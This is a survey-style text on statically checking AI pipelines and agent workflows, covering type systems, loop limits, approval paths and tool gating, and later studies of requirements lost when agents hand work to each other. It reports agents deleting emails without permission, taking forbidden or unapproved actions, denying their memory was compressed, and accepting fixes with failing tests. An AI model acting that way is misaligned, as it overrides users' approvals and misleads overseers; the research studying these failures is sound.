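A VAE compresses images into Latents and restores them. The variables h and w stand for height and width, and a for the VAE's architecture. Two functions look up the values that depend on the architecture, so a single schema covers every architecture. The function sf gives the factor by which the VAE shrinks an image's height and width, and ch gives the number of channels in the result. For SD1.5 these are 8 and 4, so an image of 512 by 768 pixels becomes a Latent of 64 by 96 with four channels.

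Schemas can also have side conditions. The component that applies a LoRA requires the LoRA and the model to have the same architecture and size class. The names can differ, because many popular models are retrained versions of others. Pony, for instance, descends from SDXL and can use SDXL's LoRAs. ComfyTy therefore stores a family tree of models and compares the roots. The facts about particular files come from a database that identifies each file by its name or, more reliably, by the data in its header.

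The checker first gives each component a fresh copy of its schema and fills in the user's settings. It then turns each connection into equations that require the output type of one component to equal the input type of the next, and adds the side conditions. Finally, it tests whether any assignment of the variables satisfies all the equations and conditions.

Checking names and checking numbers require different methods. For names, ComfyTy uses unification, which merges variables that must be equal and fails if two different names end up in the same group. If a user applies an SD1.5 LoRA to an SDXL model, the side condition becomes arch(SDXL) = arch(SD15). SDXL and SD1.5 are separate roots in the tree of model families, so the workflow fails the check. An SDXL LoRA on a Pony model passes because both sides reduce to SDXL.

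Once ComfyTy knows the architectures, it only has to check that the sizes are compatible. Some sizes must be divisible by a particular number. A video's width, for example, may have to be a multiple of 16. Two such conditions can conflict even if each can be met alone. For example, no whole number x makes both x and x + 2 multiples of 4. ComfyTy solves divisibility conditions exactly, over the whole numbers, but it solves ordinary equations over fractions because that is simpler. It can therefore accept a system with no whole-number solution, such as 2x = 2y + 1, but it never reports a conflict in a system that has one.

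### Components without a schema

Ma and colleagues wrote schemas for 147 components, but ComfyUI's users have published thousands of add-on packs. A checker that required a schema for every component would reject most real workflows, so ComfyTy uses gradual typing, which Jeremy Siek and Walid Taha introduced in 2006 for programs in which only some parts have types.

A component without a schema gets the unknown type, written "?", at each input and output. ComfyUI's own label still applies, but any further details are unknown. A connection with "?" at either end adds no constraint, and constraints don't pass through the component. If the policy assistant used an outside company's Ranker with no schema, a checker of this kind could still compare the question encoder with the index, but it couldn't establish that the Writer receives at most five passages.

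Ma and colleagues considered guessing how values flow through such components, for example by assuming that an unknown resizing step keeps the model family. They decided against it because a wrong guess would make the checker reject a working pipeline.

### What the theorems assume

ComfyTy's soundness theorem rules out compatibility errors at components with schemas and guarantees that every value these components produce has the type ComfyTy inferred for it. If a compatibility error occurs in an accepted workflow, the first one is at a component without a schema. The theorem also covers silent errors, such as restoring an image with the wrong VAE, because the proof tracks which model produced each value.

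The proof follows the workflow from start to finish. A component's inputs come either from a component with a schema, whose outputs have the right types by the previous step of the proof, or from somewhere the checker can't see. Because of the second case, the theorem has to assume that the run-time values, including the outputs of unknown components, all fit together with the rest in one whole-number solution. Meeting every condition that ComfyTy reports isn't always enough.

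The other assumption is that every schema is faithful. The proofs of faithfulness depend on one version of ComfyUI (0.27.0), standard facts about the software beneath it, and a database that identifies files correctly. After an update, someone may have to check the affected schemas again.

A second theorem, the gradual guarantee, states that removing a schema never causes ComfyTy to reject a workflow it used to accept. This holds because removing a schema only removes constraints, so any solution to the original constraints still satisfies the ones that are left. A team can therefore add schemas one at a time, and the missing ones will never cause a false alarm. The theorem also helps locate the source of a failure. Suppose a component with a schema fails in an accepted workflow. If the schemas are faithful and the workflow's own inputs were consistent with the constraints, then values from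 components without schemas must be involved, though the theorem doesn't identify which ones.

### How many faults ComfyTy finds

To test detection, Ma and colleagues took 132 official workflows that ran correctly and broke them in various ways, for instance by swapping a model file. They then ran every altered workflow and counted only the faults they could confirm, which came to 500. Of these, 417 caused an error and 83 silently spoiled the picture. ComfyUI's own checks accepted all 500, and ComfyTy caught 332:

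| Injected fault | Confirmed | Caught by ComfyTy |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed image taken from another workflow | 116 | 116 (100%) |
| Model file swapped | 275 | 174 (63%) |
| Value sent along the wrong path | 34 | 22 (65%) |
| Size requirement broken | 52 | 16 (31%) |
| Other | 23 | 4 (17%) |
| Total | 500 | 332 (66%) |

The weak result on sizes is surprising, since type systems for numerical code usually track sizes. One known gap is that ComfyTy's arithmetic can't describe a step that crops an image down to the nearest permitted size.

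ComfyTy also accepted all 765 of ComfyUI's official workflows, so it raised no false alarms. A checker that accepted everything would do the same, but together with the 332 detections this is a good result. It partly reflects ComfyTy's caution in not rejecting components it couldn't check. About 18% of the components in those workflows had no schema, and in 3% of the workflows no component had one.

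ComfyTy caught real failures at about the same rate, rejecting 67% of the 108 rebuilt from user reports. But 82% of these were mismatched model families, which the type system was designed to catch, so the rate may not hold for a different mix of failures.

Detection drops faster than schema coverage does. Ma and colleagues took 169 faulty workflows that ComfyTy had caught, in which every component had a schema, and deleted schemas in 100 random orders. With schemas removed for half of the component classes, only 17.7% of the detections survived. A mismatch involves several components, and ComfyTy usually needs the schemas of all of them. When half the schemas are gone, a detection that depends on two has about a one in four chance of surviving, and one that depends on three has about a one in eight chance. The measured figure is between the two. But all the detections together involved only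 29 of the 123 component classes, so a team with limited time could get most of the benefit from a few well-chosen schemas.

Checking is cheap. The median time was 5.46 milliseconds, and running the workflow typically took more than 3,000 times as long.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether ComfyTy's error reports help people. Ten participants with at least three months' experience of such tools each examined 12 workflows, half of them with ComfyTy's report. Six of the workflows had a silent fault, two crashed and four were fine. With the reports, participants located 87.5% of the faults, up from 35.0% without them, and chose a valid repair for 62.5%, up from 30.0%. The reports didn't lead them to see faults in good workflows, which they judged correctly in 19 of 20 cases without a report and 20 of 20 with one. The group was small, and participants picked repairs from a menu without carrying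 them out, but none did worse with the reports on any measure. The lower figure for repairs suggests that finding a mismatch is easier than deciding which side of it to change.

### Tables that keep their meaning

Data pipelines, which turn raw company records into tables for analysis, have the same problem, but their components pass tables instead of messages. *Not Your Usual Type(s)* (Montana, Marc and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bauplan, a platform for such pipelines, treats a table's contract as its type. The contract lists each column with its data type, whether it may contain empty values and which earlier column it comes from.

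Montana and colleagues' running example uses passenger records from the Titanic. One step outputs a ticket-class column that a later step needs, and Bauplan can check that handoff at three points. While someone writes the code, an ordinary type checker catches obvious misuse, though so far only in Python. Before the run, the platform compares the contracts of neighbouring steps and rejects the pipeline if one has dropped the column or changed it from a number to text. During the run, it compares the actual table with the contract before saving anything, which catches a step whose code doesn't do what its contract declares. The design draws on experience with millions of jobs, but the paper gives no figures on how many failures it prevents.

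Two tables can have the correct column types and still produce wrong totals when joined. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (Karayannidis, 2026) focuses on a table's grain, meaning what one row represents. Suppose one table records a customer's daily revenue by sales channel, with 60 dollars online and 40 in the shop. Another records the units sold by product, with one, two and three units of three products. If an analyst joins the tables on customer and date, the join pairs each of the two channels with each of the three products, giving six rows. Summing those rows gives 300 dollars of revenue instead of 100, and 12 units instead of 6. Test data with one channel and one product would not reveal the error, because the totals would be right.

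The same mistake could affect the policy assistant. If a developer joined the passages to a table with one row per policy version, every passage would appear once per version, and the Ranker's top five might be five copies of the same text.

Karayannidis's method gives each operation a rule for working out the grain of its output from the grain of its inputs. A program can then calculate the grain at the end of the pipeline without reading any data and compare it with the grain the designer declared. He proves that any pipeline built from these operations with matching types has the correct grain. The method expresses business rules as conditions that must hold before and after each operation. When the conditions of neighbouring operations fit together, the only check left for run time is whether the incoming data meet the conditions at the pipeline's entrance. The guarantee covers only what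 the designer specified, and the running code must also match the design. One company uses the method in production, but Karayannidis is still measuring how many defects it catches.

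## How can the order and wiring of agent steps be checked before a run?

A message can have the right type and still arrive too early or not at all. Checking the order and wiring means looking for dead ends, deadlocks, unbounded loops and actions taken before their approval. In the policy assistant, a dead end would be a draft that no connection carries to the Checker. A deadlock would be a Sender that waits for a reviewer's approval while the reviewer waits for the Sender's preview. The Writer and Checker form an unbounded loop if the Writer rewrites every rejected draft and the Checker keeps rejecting. The Sender acts before its approval if it emails the contractor while the reviewer is still reading. These faults all depend on how the designer connected the steps, so a program can look for them without calling a model.

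### Wiring as a program

In plumbing, the language that Waites describes, the connections between agents are the program. Its types describe streams of messages instead of single values, so a stream of strings has the type !string. Four connectors join the streams:

| Connector | Takes | Gives |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | One stream | The same stream twice |
| Discard | One stream | Nothing |
| Merge | Two streams of the same type | One stream with their values interleaved |
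| Barrier | Two streams of any types | One stream of pairs, with a value from each |

Two further operations work on single values: map changes each one, and filter drops those that fail a test.

Components combine in sequence or in parallel. Parallel components keep separate streams, so if two Checkers must judge the same draft, a designer puts a copy before them to give each one the draft and a barrier after them to pair their verdicts. Merge is mainly useful for feedback. A language model has only one input stream, so a Writer that takes both new questions and corrections needs a merge to put them into that stream one after another.

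A barrier can cause a deadlock, because if one of its streams never delivers, everything after the barrier waits. Waites says the compiler can check for deadlocks only "within limits". The project's guide, Quantum Software Lab's *Plumbing*, adds that the tool does not prove that every pipeline terminates.

### Keeping the source documents from a critic

Waites's main example writes a cover letter for a job application. A composer drafts the letter from a CV and notes, and a checker compares the draft with those sources. A critic then scores how persuasive it is without seeing the sources, much as an employer would read it. In simplified form, the wiring is:

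```
CV and notes            → composer → checker
checker, if it rejects  → composer   (verdict, commentary)
checker, if it accepts  → critic     (verdict, commentary, draft)
critic, below 85        → composer   (score, review)
critic, 85 or more      → output     (draft)
```

No line connects the CV to the critic, so the critic never receives it. A prompt telling the critic to ignore the CV would work only if the model followed it.

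The separation has a gap because the critic also receives the checker's commentary, which is free text and could quote the CV at length. The compiler accepts this because a quotation is still a string. Passing the critic only the draft would close the gap.

As printed, the example also sends the CV only to the composer. The checker needs it too, so it must get it some other way, perhaps through a search tool in its configuration, which Waites leaves out. A tool like that in the critic's configuration would bypass the wiring. *Artificial Organisations* (2026), also by Waites, describes a system that prevents this in code. Its critic has functions for listing public documents, drafts and feedback, but not the function for retrieving source materials. However, plumbing doesn't isolate secrets between the processes it starts, so its wiring protects against careless design but not hostile code.

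The compiler also accepts some incomplete designs. If a designer leaves out the second line of the wiring, all the remaining types still match, even though Waites writes that static typing makes it impossible to forget a connection. The filter then drops each rejected draft, and the user gets neither a letter nor an error. Even with all five lines in place, a critic that never gives 85 keeps the composer rewriting forever, because the example has no limit on rounds.

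### Putting messages in order

Session types describe the order of messages in a conversation, such as "send a number, receive a yes or no, end". They go back to Kohei Honda's work in 1993. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) applies them to an agent whose memory is filling up. When the agent's input passes 150,000 tokens, a second process pauses the agent, fetches its memory, has another model summarise it, puts the summary back and lets the agent resume. The agent must acknowledge or answer each command before the next one goes out. Without the pause, the agent could answer a new message while the other model was still summarising, and the summary would then overwrite that exchange.

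The compiler turns this protocol into a chain of barriers. Each barrier holds the next command until it receives a signal that the previous step has finished. The result is a dense set of connections that Waites would not want to build by hand. In a test, the process cut 3,404 tokens to 541.

The protocol guarantees the order of the steps but not that they all happen. It has no timeout, so if the agent never returns its memory, it stays paused. It also doesn't control how the agent interprets the result. After the test, the agent denied that anyone had compressed its memory and said the summary was a briefing it had received at the start. Adding one line of context with the number of compressions so far corrected this.

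### When does a loop end?

Liu's language for building agents, $\lambda_A$, gives every loop a limit. A loop has a body $e$, a current state $v$ and a maximum number of rounds $n$, and it runs by two rules:

$$\text{fix}_0\; e\; v \to v \qquad\qquad \text{fix}_n\; e\; v \to e\;(\lambda x.\ \text{fix}_{n-1}\; e\; x)\; v$$

In each round, the body receives the state and a way to call the loop again with the limit lowered by one. At zero, the loop returns the state unchanged. The termination theorem guarantees that such a loop ends within $n$ rounds if every model call and tool call ends. The guarantee does not hold if a tool hangs.

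The proof also assumes that each round calls the loop again at most once, which the typing rule doesn't require. A well-typed body can call the loop twice. It still ends, but with a limit of 20 it can take $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, rounds. Ordinary agent loops call themselves once, so the limit of $n$ holds for them.

Liu uses this theorem to derive a cost limit of $n$ times the price of the most expensive call, which is 20 cents for 20 rounds at one cent a call. But a typical round includes both a model call and a tool call, so Liu's own tests double the limit. A research agent limited to 20 rounds could make up to 40 calls, but it made 15.

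A loop that runs out of rounds still satisfies the type safety theorem described earlier, because an unfinished state has the same type as a finished one. If the Checker rejected 20 drafts in a row, the last would still have type Draft, and the next component couldn't distinguish it from a draft that had passed. The designer can avoid this by giving the loop a return type with two cases, "finished" and "gave up".

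Liu checked these proofs in Coq, a program that verifies every step of a proof. All 42 theorems are fully proved, in 1,519 lines. The proofs assume that every model and tool call is a function that always returns, so they don't cover timeouts. They also don't cover the translation from real configuration files into $\lambda_A$, which Liu could test but not prove correct because those files have no formal meaning of their own.

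Liu also built a linter, a program that looks for likely mistakes without running anything, and applied it to 835 public agent configurations. It flagged 786 of them (94.1%) as incomplete. This overstates the share with real defects, because many projects set the missing values in Python code, which the linter didn't read. In a manual check of 50 findings, the values were also missing from the code in only 27 (54%). When the linter also read the Python code, 27 of its 28 remaining findings in that sample were correct.

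The first version of the linter reported 483 configurations with no tool for ending the loop. In 300 of these, the framework ends the loop itself, and another 95 have a limit on rounds. The linter could find no way to stop the loop in the remaining 88, or about 11% of all configurations.

### An exit is not always a limit

A loop can have an exit condition but no limit on the number of rounds. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, give an example from Bisheng, an open-source platform for building AI applications. Its code keeps calling a model as long as the model's reply contains a tool call. Each round adds to the message history, so each call costs more than the last. The loop usually ends, but only because the model eventually returns a reply without a tool call.

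The tool IAL-Scan traces how a project's code and framework can lead back to the same model or tool call. It then checks whether a fixed limit covers the whole repeated path. For example, a cap on one agent's turns doesn't stop an outer loop that keeps restarting that agent.

In 6,549 repositories, IAL-Scan found 340 candidate loops, which a language model narrowed to 74 reports. Two of the authors read the code for each report and confirmed 68 in 47 projects, or 0.7% of the repositories. This rate is much lower than Liu's, which fits the difference in method, since IAL-Scan analyzes the code and counts framework defaults as limits. Hou and colleagues did not run the loops, so they confirmed only that the 68 could run without limit. The figures also don't show how many such loops the tool missed.

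### Finding a dead end in existing code

Most teams won't rewrite their agents in a new language. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts the wiring from code written for four common frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. It turns each project into a graph and labels each step by kind, such as model call, tool, router or human.

One of their examples is an agent that sorts incoming email. A router sends each message to an urgent or a normal handler. A developer adds a drafting step after the normal handler and forgets to connect it to the sending step. Agentproof searches outwards from the start and flags any reachable step that has no way on and isn't an exit. It remembers how it reached each step, so it can print the path:

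```
start → classify → router → normal handler → draft response (stuck)
```

A test that used only urgent emails would never have revealed this. A second search runs backwards from the exits and finds agents stuck in a loop with no path to an exit. It found such a loop in a brainstorming workflow, where the agents took turns with no way to finish.

Xavier and colleagues evaluated Agentproof on 18 workflows they wrote themselves, deliberately including typical faults. It found all the structural faults, which affected five of the workflows. This shows that the checks work, but not how common such faults are. The checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 steps.

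Extraction is the weaker part. It found steps and connections without error in 27 test cases, but these were small stand-ins for real projects. In LangGraph, Agentproof identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it would mistake an approval step called "manager_signoff" for a model call and raise a false alarm. It might also count a model step called "humanize_tone" as an approval, which is worse because a missing human approval could then go unnoticed.

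### Approval on every path

To check for an approval before an action, Agentproof removes all the human steps from the graph and searches again from the start. If it can still reach the action, some path avoids the human. Suppose the policy assistant has these two branches:

```
Checker → Sender              (every claim confirmed)
Checker → Reviewer → Sender   (some claim unconfirmed)
```

With the Reviewer removed, the first branch still leads to the Sender, so the check fails. This result is correct if the company wants a person to approve every message, but it is a false alarm if the company wants approval only for unconfirmed claims. The graph doesn't record which drafts take which branch.

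The check establishes only that every path to the Sender goes through a human step. A pipeline that passes could still send a message the person rejected, or send a second message in a loop without separate approval.

A simpler version of the check tests only whether a workflow has a human step anywhere. Ten of the 18 workflows had none. Xavier and colleagues report one false alarm and a precision of 0.75, excluding debatable cases. That implies that only three of the ten were clear violations and six were debatable.

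Agentproof also has a small language for rules about order, such as "a draft must lead to a check". It turns this rule into a machine with three states. A draft moves the machine from idle to waiting, and a check moves it back. A second draft while the machine is waiting moves it to violated. Agentproof then searches every reachable combination of a step in the graph and a state of the machine. If the Writer can retry a badly formatted draft, the search reports the path Writer, Writer, because the second draft comes before any check.

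These rules can't check what happened before a step. One sample policy requires a deployment to lead to an approval, and an agent that deploys first and asks afterwards satisfies it. As the paper defines the machine, an agent that deploys once and never asks also satisfies it, since only a second deployment counts as a violation. The paper does report catching a missing review after an email draft, so the software may handle the end of a run separately. To check that approval comes before an action, a designer should use the search with the human steps removed.

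### What each step leaves for the next

Steps can be in the right order even if one of them lacks information it needs. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its first layer checks connections and variables. Its second gives each step a precondition and a postcondition, much as in Hoare's logic, and checks that the earlier steps establish everything the next step requires. In the policy assistant, the Writer might require every passage to have an identifier. If the Ranker's postcondition didn't include that, the check would fail at the Writer.

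A workflow for repairing software had a subtler fault. Under its instructions, a verifying step had to use the evidence from the repair, but every step was set to run without the earlier conversation, so the evidence would not have reached it. The second layer detected this before any run.

The proof rests on an assumption that Wang and colleagues call LLMExec. Let $\Pi$ stand for everything that holds before step $v_i$. Then

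$$\Pi \models \text{pre}_i \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, \Pi' = \text{LLM}(v_i, \Pi)\ \text{ such that }\ \Pi' \models \text{post}_i$$

The formula means that if the precondition holds, the model can produce a result that meets the postcondition. The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so the formula doesn't guarantee that the model will succeed every time. If a workflow passes the check, its steps fit together as long as each one succeeds.

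If a step violates its postcondition, the proof no longer covers the steps after it. For example, if the Writer adds a claim with no citation when its postcondition forbids this, the Checker's precondition is false, and the proof gives no reason to trust the Checker's output. The run still continues unless something tests the draft.

The third layer checks the record of an actual run for such failures. It uses Lean for exact conditions, Python programs for some others, and a language model as judge for vague ones. In one run, GPT-5.2 fixed only the symptom of a bug in Django, a web framework, and the verifying step accepted the fix although tests were still failing. The third layer traced the fault to that step. A model then rewrote the step's instructions, and the next run fixed the bug.

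Workflows that passed the second layer performed better. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write candidate workflows. On each of two benchmarks, they compared three workflows that had passed with three that had failed, using five models. On 50 hard software problems, the passing workflows solved 58.3% and the failing ones 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%.

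Six workflows per benchmark is a very small sample, and the passing ones also tended to have better retry loops. Some conditions amount to design advice. For example, one requires a workflow to judge the options of a multiple-choice question independently or all together, so that earlier judgments don't influence later ones. Of the 40 workflows for the paper questions, 21 failed the second layer, but only 8 still failed once the researchers removed the conditions that apply to a workflow as a whole. The gain may therefore come partly from good design advice rather than from catching missing information.

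A language model also wrote the conditions. The researchers checked 1,460 of them by hand and found 36 errors, mostly conditions that were too lenient. Correcting these errors did not change any verdicts.

### Opening a tool only after a yes

An airline's policy may require an agent to get a customer's explicit "yes" before it changes a booking. Most systems put this rule in the prompt and give the model every tool from the start. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) makes the available tools depend on the state of the conversation. The idea comes from typestate, which Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini introduced in 1986. A compiler can use typestate to check that ordinary code opens a file before reading it, but it can't check what a model will do, so Concordat enforces the rule during the run.

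In Concordat, the developer declares which tools are available in each state and which state follows each tool call. Before a run, Concordat checks that the conversation can reach every state and that every state can lead to a permitted ending. It also checks agents that developers derive from an existing one. If a refund agent requires an identity check and human approval, Concordat rejects a "fast" version with a tool that skips straight to the refund. During the run, it offers the model only the current state's tools and blocks any other call before it takes effect.

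Sikaroudi tested this on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The Concordat agent had two states. It could always look things up, but it could change a booking only if the customer's latest message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah". Sikaroudi also told the simulated customers to resist the first request for confirmation by saying something like "just do it and stop asking".

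| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Tasks with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (three runs) | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (three runs) | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 (one run) | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 (one run) | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

The zeros were certain because the experiment counted violations with the same test for "yes" that controlled the tools. The real finding is that the standard agent broke the rule in about a quarter of the tasks, even though the rule was in its prompt. With cooperative customers, the standard Haiku agent never broke it. The benchmark's scoring missed many of the violations. In the first Haiku run under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still got full marks, because the booking ended up as expected.

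Neither difference in tasks passed is statistically significant, though a study this small could miss a modest drop in the Concordat agent's pass rate. With Haiku, the standard agent passed 13 tasks that the Concordat agent failed. In 11 of these, the Concordat agent gave up and transferred the reluctant customer to a human. Sikaroudi then added instructions to keep asking politely, and with gpt-4.1 the Concordat agent transferred fewer customers than the standard one. The model also changed, so the instructions may not be the reason.

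The rule in this experiment is also looser than the policy it enforces. A "yes" lets the agent use any tool that can change a booking until the customer's next message, so the agent could describe one change and make another. The word test would also accept "yes, but not that one". Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button. Full enforcement would also require the confirmation to specify the exact change and permit only that one.

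### Before the run and during it

All five systems do some of their work before a run and some during or after it:

| System | Before the run | During or after the run |
|---|---|---|
| Plumbing | Matches the types of connected streams and compiles the order of messages | Refuses messages of the wrong type and holds back steps until earlier ones finish |
| $\lambda_A$ | Checks types and looks for missing prompts, models and stop tools | Stops at failed runtime tests and at the limit on rounds |
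| Agentproof | Searches every path for dead ends, missing approvals and broken rules | Can apply the same order rules to live events |
| Lean4Agent | Proves that each step's needs follow from earlier steps, if those succeed | Searches the record of a run for the step that failed |
| Concordat | Checks that every state can lead to an ending and that derived agents keep the protocol | Withholds tools and blocks calls that the current state doesn't allow |

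Before a run, a program can verify that the agent can change a booking only in the "confirmed" state. But a particular customer's answer is known only during the run, so a system has to check for a yes then and be able to stop the agent. Concordat can block the call that changes the booking, and so can Agentproof if a team connects its rules to live events. Lean4Agent's third layer, as Wang and colleagues used it, found the faulty step only after the run, which helps with the next attempt but would be too late to prevent an unwanted booking change.

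## Do requirements survive when one model briefs another?

When one model briefs another, the brief usually conveys the facts but often omits the conditions on using them. A type checker can't detect this loss when the brief is free text.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models build agents, describes a small case in which an orchestrator (a model that divides a job among other models) had a second model write code for reviewing a contract. The contract would arrive in a field named file_data, but the brief left out that name and described the document text only as "whatever is in the input". The resulting code looked for fields named content, data and b64, so it never read the contract.

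A schema would have prevented this, because ordinary code can copy a field name into every brief. A requirement that exists only as a sentence, such as "don't send this until I confirm", is harder to preserve.

### Losses without an attacker

Much of the loss comes from summarising. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compared one agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain inherited only a 300-character note, and between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history was lost. When each new agent received the complete record instead, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not itself reduce performance.

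The size of the loss depends heavily on the model. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) gave models bank compliance cases and counted the facts that one component found but left out of its written report to the component deciding the case. With Qwen2.5-32B, an orchestrator with subagents lost 22 of 26 such facts. With gpt-4.1-mini, it lost 1 of 18. A single agent lost none, since it had no report to write. These counts are small, and the models handled only 8 of 596 cases fully correctly, so the figures describe the handoffs rather than a deployable system. The deciding component failed to escalate a case when the report left out a warning sign, and escalated one needlessly when the report left out evidence that cleared the customer.

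An agent can also brief itself badly when software replaces its long conversation with a summary, as in Waites's memory example. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before the summary and deleted emails in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction right after the summary reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so the omission wasn't the only cause.

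Agents violate users' requirements more often in longer chains of command. In *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 600 ordinary office tasks, each user reserved certain actions for their own approval. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. The rate was 2.7% with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three. The deeper systems also had more agents and made more tool calls, so depth may not be the only reason for the increase.

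### When a blocker turns into a caveat

A handoff can mention a requirement without presenting it as binding. Suppose someone wants to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but external sharing requires approval that the security team hasn't given. A reviewer reports this as a blocker. The handoff mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality, and the next agent sends the summary.

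Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such cases in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In each episode, one model call, the reviewer, received the full record. A second call wrote the handoff. A third, the executor, received the handoff and the goal, but not the full policy, and chose an action from a short list. The main experiment had 1,296 episodes across six model configurations. The reviewer had correctly found the blocker in every episode, so any later failure came from the handoff or the executor.

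The study describes a blocker by four fields: whether work must stop, what is missing, who can supply it and what the agent may do instead. A blocker counts as deactivated when the handoff no longer makes the action depend on resolving it. Either some of this information has gone missing or the wording has turned the blocker into a caveat. These are the results for six of the fourteen conditions:

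| How the handoff treated the blocker | Blockers deactivated | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Copied it unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it but kept a schema | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

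The 97.2% is 70 of 72 episodes, not a share of all 1,296. The steps were also simulated in a single reply from one model call. But when Sun and colleagues repeated this condition in the agent frameworks AutoGen and LangGraph, all 16 blockers lost their force.

Most of the conditions put pressure on whoever wrote the handoff, for example by mentioning a deadline, so the rates don't predict how often an everyday handoff fails. But some loss occurred with less pressure. In a smaller comparison with 48 episodes per method, a one-step summary deactivated 25% of blockers and a two-step summary deactivated all of them.

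Across all conditions, including the unchanged copies, deactivation rates ranged from 16.2% for Qwen3.5-397B to 70.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro without reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini had a rate of 22.7% and never took a forbidden action.

The model that wrote the handoffs also made some of the judgments used in the deactivation score. As a check, five other models judged 240 handoffs without knowing which condition each came from. Their majority judgment matched the score 93% of the time on whether a handoff still stopped the action, but only 65% of the time on whether it named the person responsible.

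### Why a safe final action can hide a damaged handoff

The forbidden-action column alone would be misleading, because compression with a schema damaged more than a quarter of the handoffs without causing any forbidden actions. A test of only the system's final actions would have missed this damage.

Sun and colleagues tested this directly by giving an executor 64 handoffs, nearly all damaged, each by two routes, for 128 runs per variant. In one variant, they repaired the handoff by inserting the four fields from the original record. In another, they left the handoff unchanged and told the executor to check for visible authorisation before acting.

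| Variant | Handoffs deactivated | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 95.3% | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields restored | 0% | 99.2% | 0% |
| Executor told to check authorisation | 95.3% | 77.3% | 1.6% |

Both changes made the executor safe, but only the first repaired the record. Suppose the policy assistant's Checker finds that a laptop exception needs finance approval, and a later summary calls that approval a formality. If the Sender checks approvals itself, it stops and the log shows a safe outcome. A purchasing tool added next month might read the same summary, skip that check and place the order. A team can catch the error earlier by comparing each handoff with its source record, as well as testing the pipeline's final action.

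The four fields didn't matter equally for preventing forbidden actions. In another test, restoring only the instruction to stop reduced these actions from 81.2% to zero, while restoring only the description of what was missing left them at 73.4%. With only the instruction to stop, however, the next agent doesn't know who can lift the block.

The repair used the correct answer, which the experimenters already had. A real pipeline could do the same only if it stored the reviewer's finding where later summaries couldn't change it. The tasks were also synthetic, and their permissions never changed, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent would correctly drop a blocker once someone had granted approval.

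### A fact survives and its restriction fades

A sentence such as "Alex has an appointment with an immigration lawyer, so tell the coordinator only that Alex is unavailable" contains a fact the coordinator needs, a private fact and a restriction on sharing the private fact. A summary can keep both facts but lose the restriction, so the next agent receives the private fact with no sign that it was restricted.

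Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 36 scenarios in areas such as scheduling, personnel and medical administration, each with about two restrictions and one fact that the next agent needed. Models summarised the scenarios under various instructions. A judge model then gave each restriction a score of 1 if the summary preserved it, 0.75 if the summary paraphrased it, 0.35 if it came out weaker and 0 if it was absent. The survival score for a summary is the average over its set of restrictions $M$:

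$$\sigma_b = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} s_m$$

A summary that keeps one of two restrictions word for word and drops the other scores 0.5. The facts get a score on the same scale. On a sample of 100 items, the judge matched human labels 92% of the time.

| Model | Restrictions, free summary | Restrictions, 25 words | Facts, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.976 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.781 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
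| Qwen3-32B | 0.939 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

The paper's abstract gives the drop as roughly 0.80 to 0.57, which is closer to DeepSeek's results than to those of the other two models. Under the 25-word limit, the models left out 25% to 39% of the restrictions entirely but none of the facts. Hedges such as "not confirmed" were preserved less well than limits on the audience.

The source texts in these scenarios average only 29 words, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model condenses a long conversation. Wang, Goyal and colleagues therefore ran the same measurement on 493 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a dataset other researchers had built from agents' records of their actions. The loss was greater there. In short summaries, restrictions scored 0.28 and facts 0.95.

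The cause is unclear. Relabelling the same restrictions as instructions instead of context changed the score by no more than about 0.07 in either direction, which is some evidence against one plausible explanation, that models treat restrictions as background and facts as the main content.

### A correct list of permitted audiences

Putting the summary into a schema didn't reliably solve the problem. In the hand-written scenarios, a schema with separate fields for facts and restrictions preserved fewer restrictions than free text with GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B, and more with DeepSeek. The schema scored higher than free text on the PrivacyLens scenarios, 0.73 to 0.47, but the schema summaries were longer than the source, while the free-text ones were a little over half its length.

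The researchers then tested whether lost restrictions lead to leaks. For each of 12 scenarios, they put the private fact in the handoff and asked a downstream model for a message under four kinds of request, giving 48 outputs per variant. GPT-5-mini revealed the private fact in all 48 outputs when the handoff had no restriction, and in 2 when it had an explicit one.

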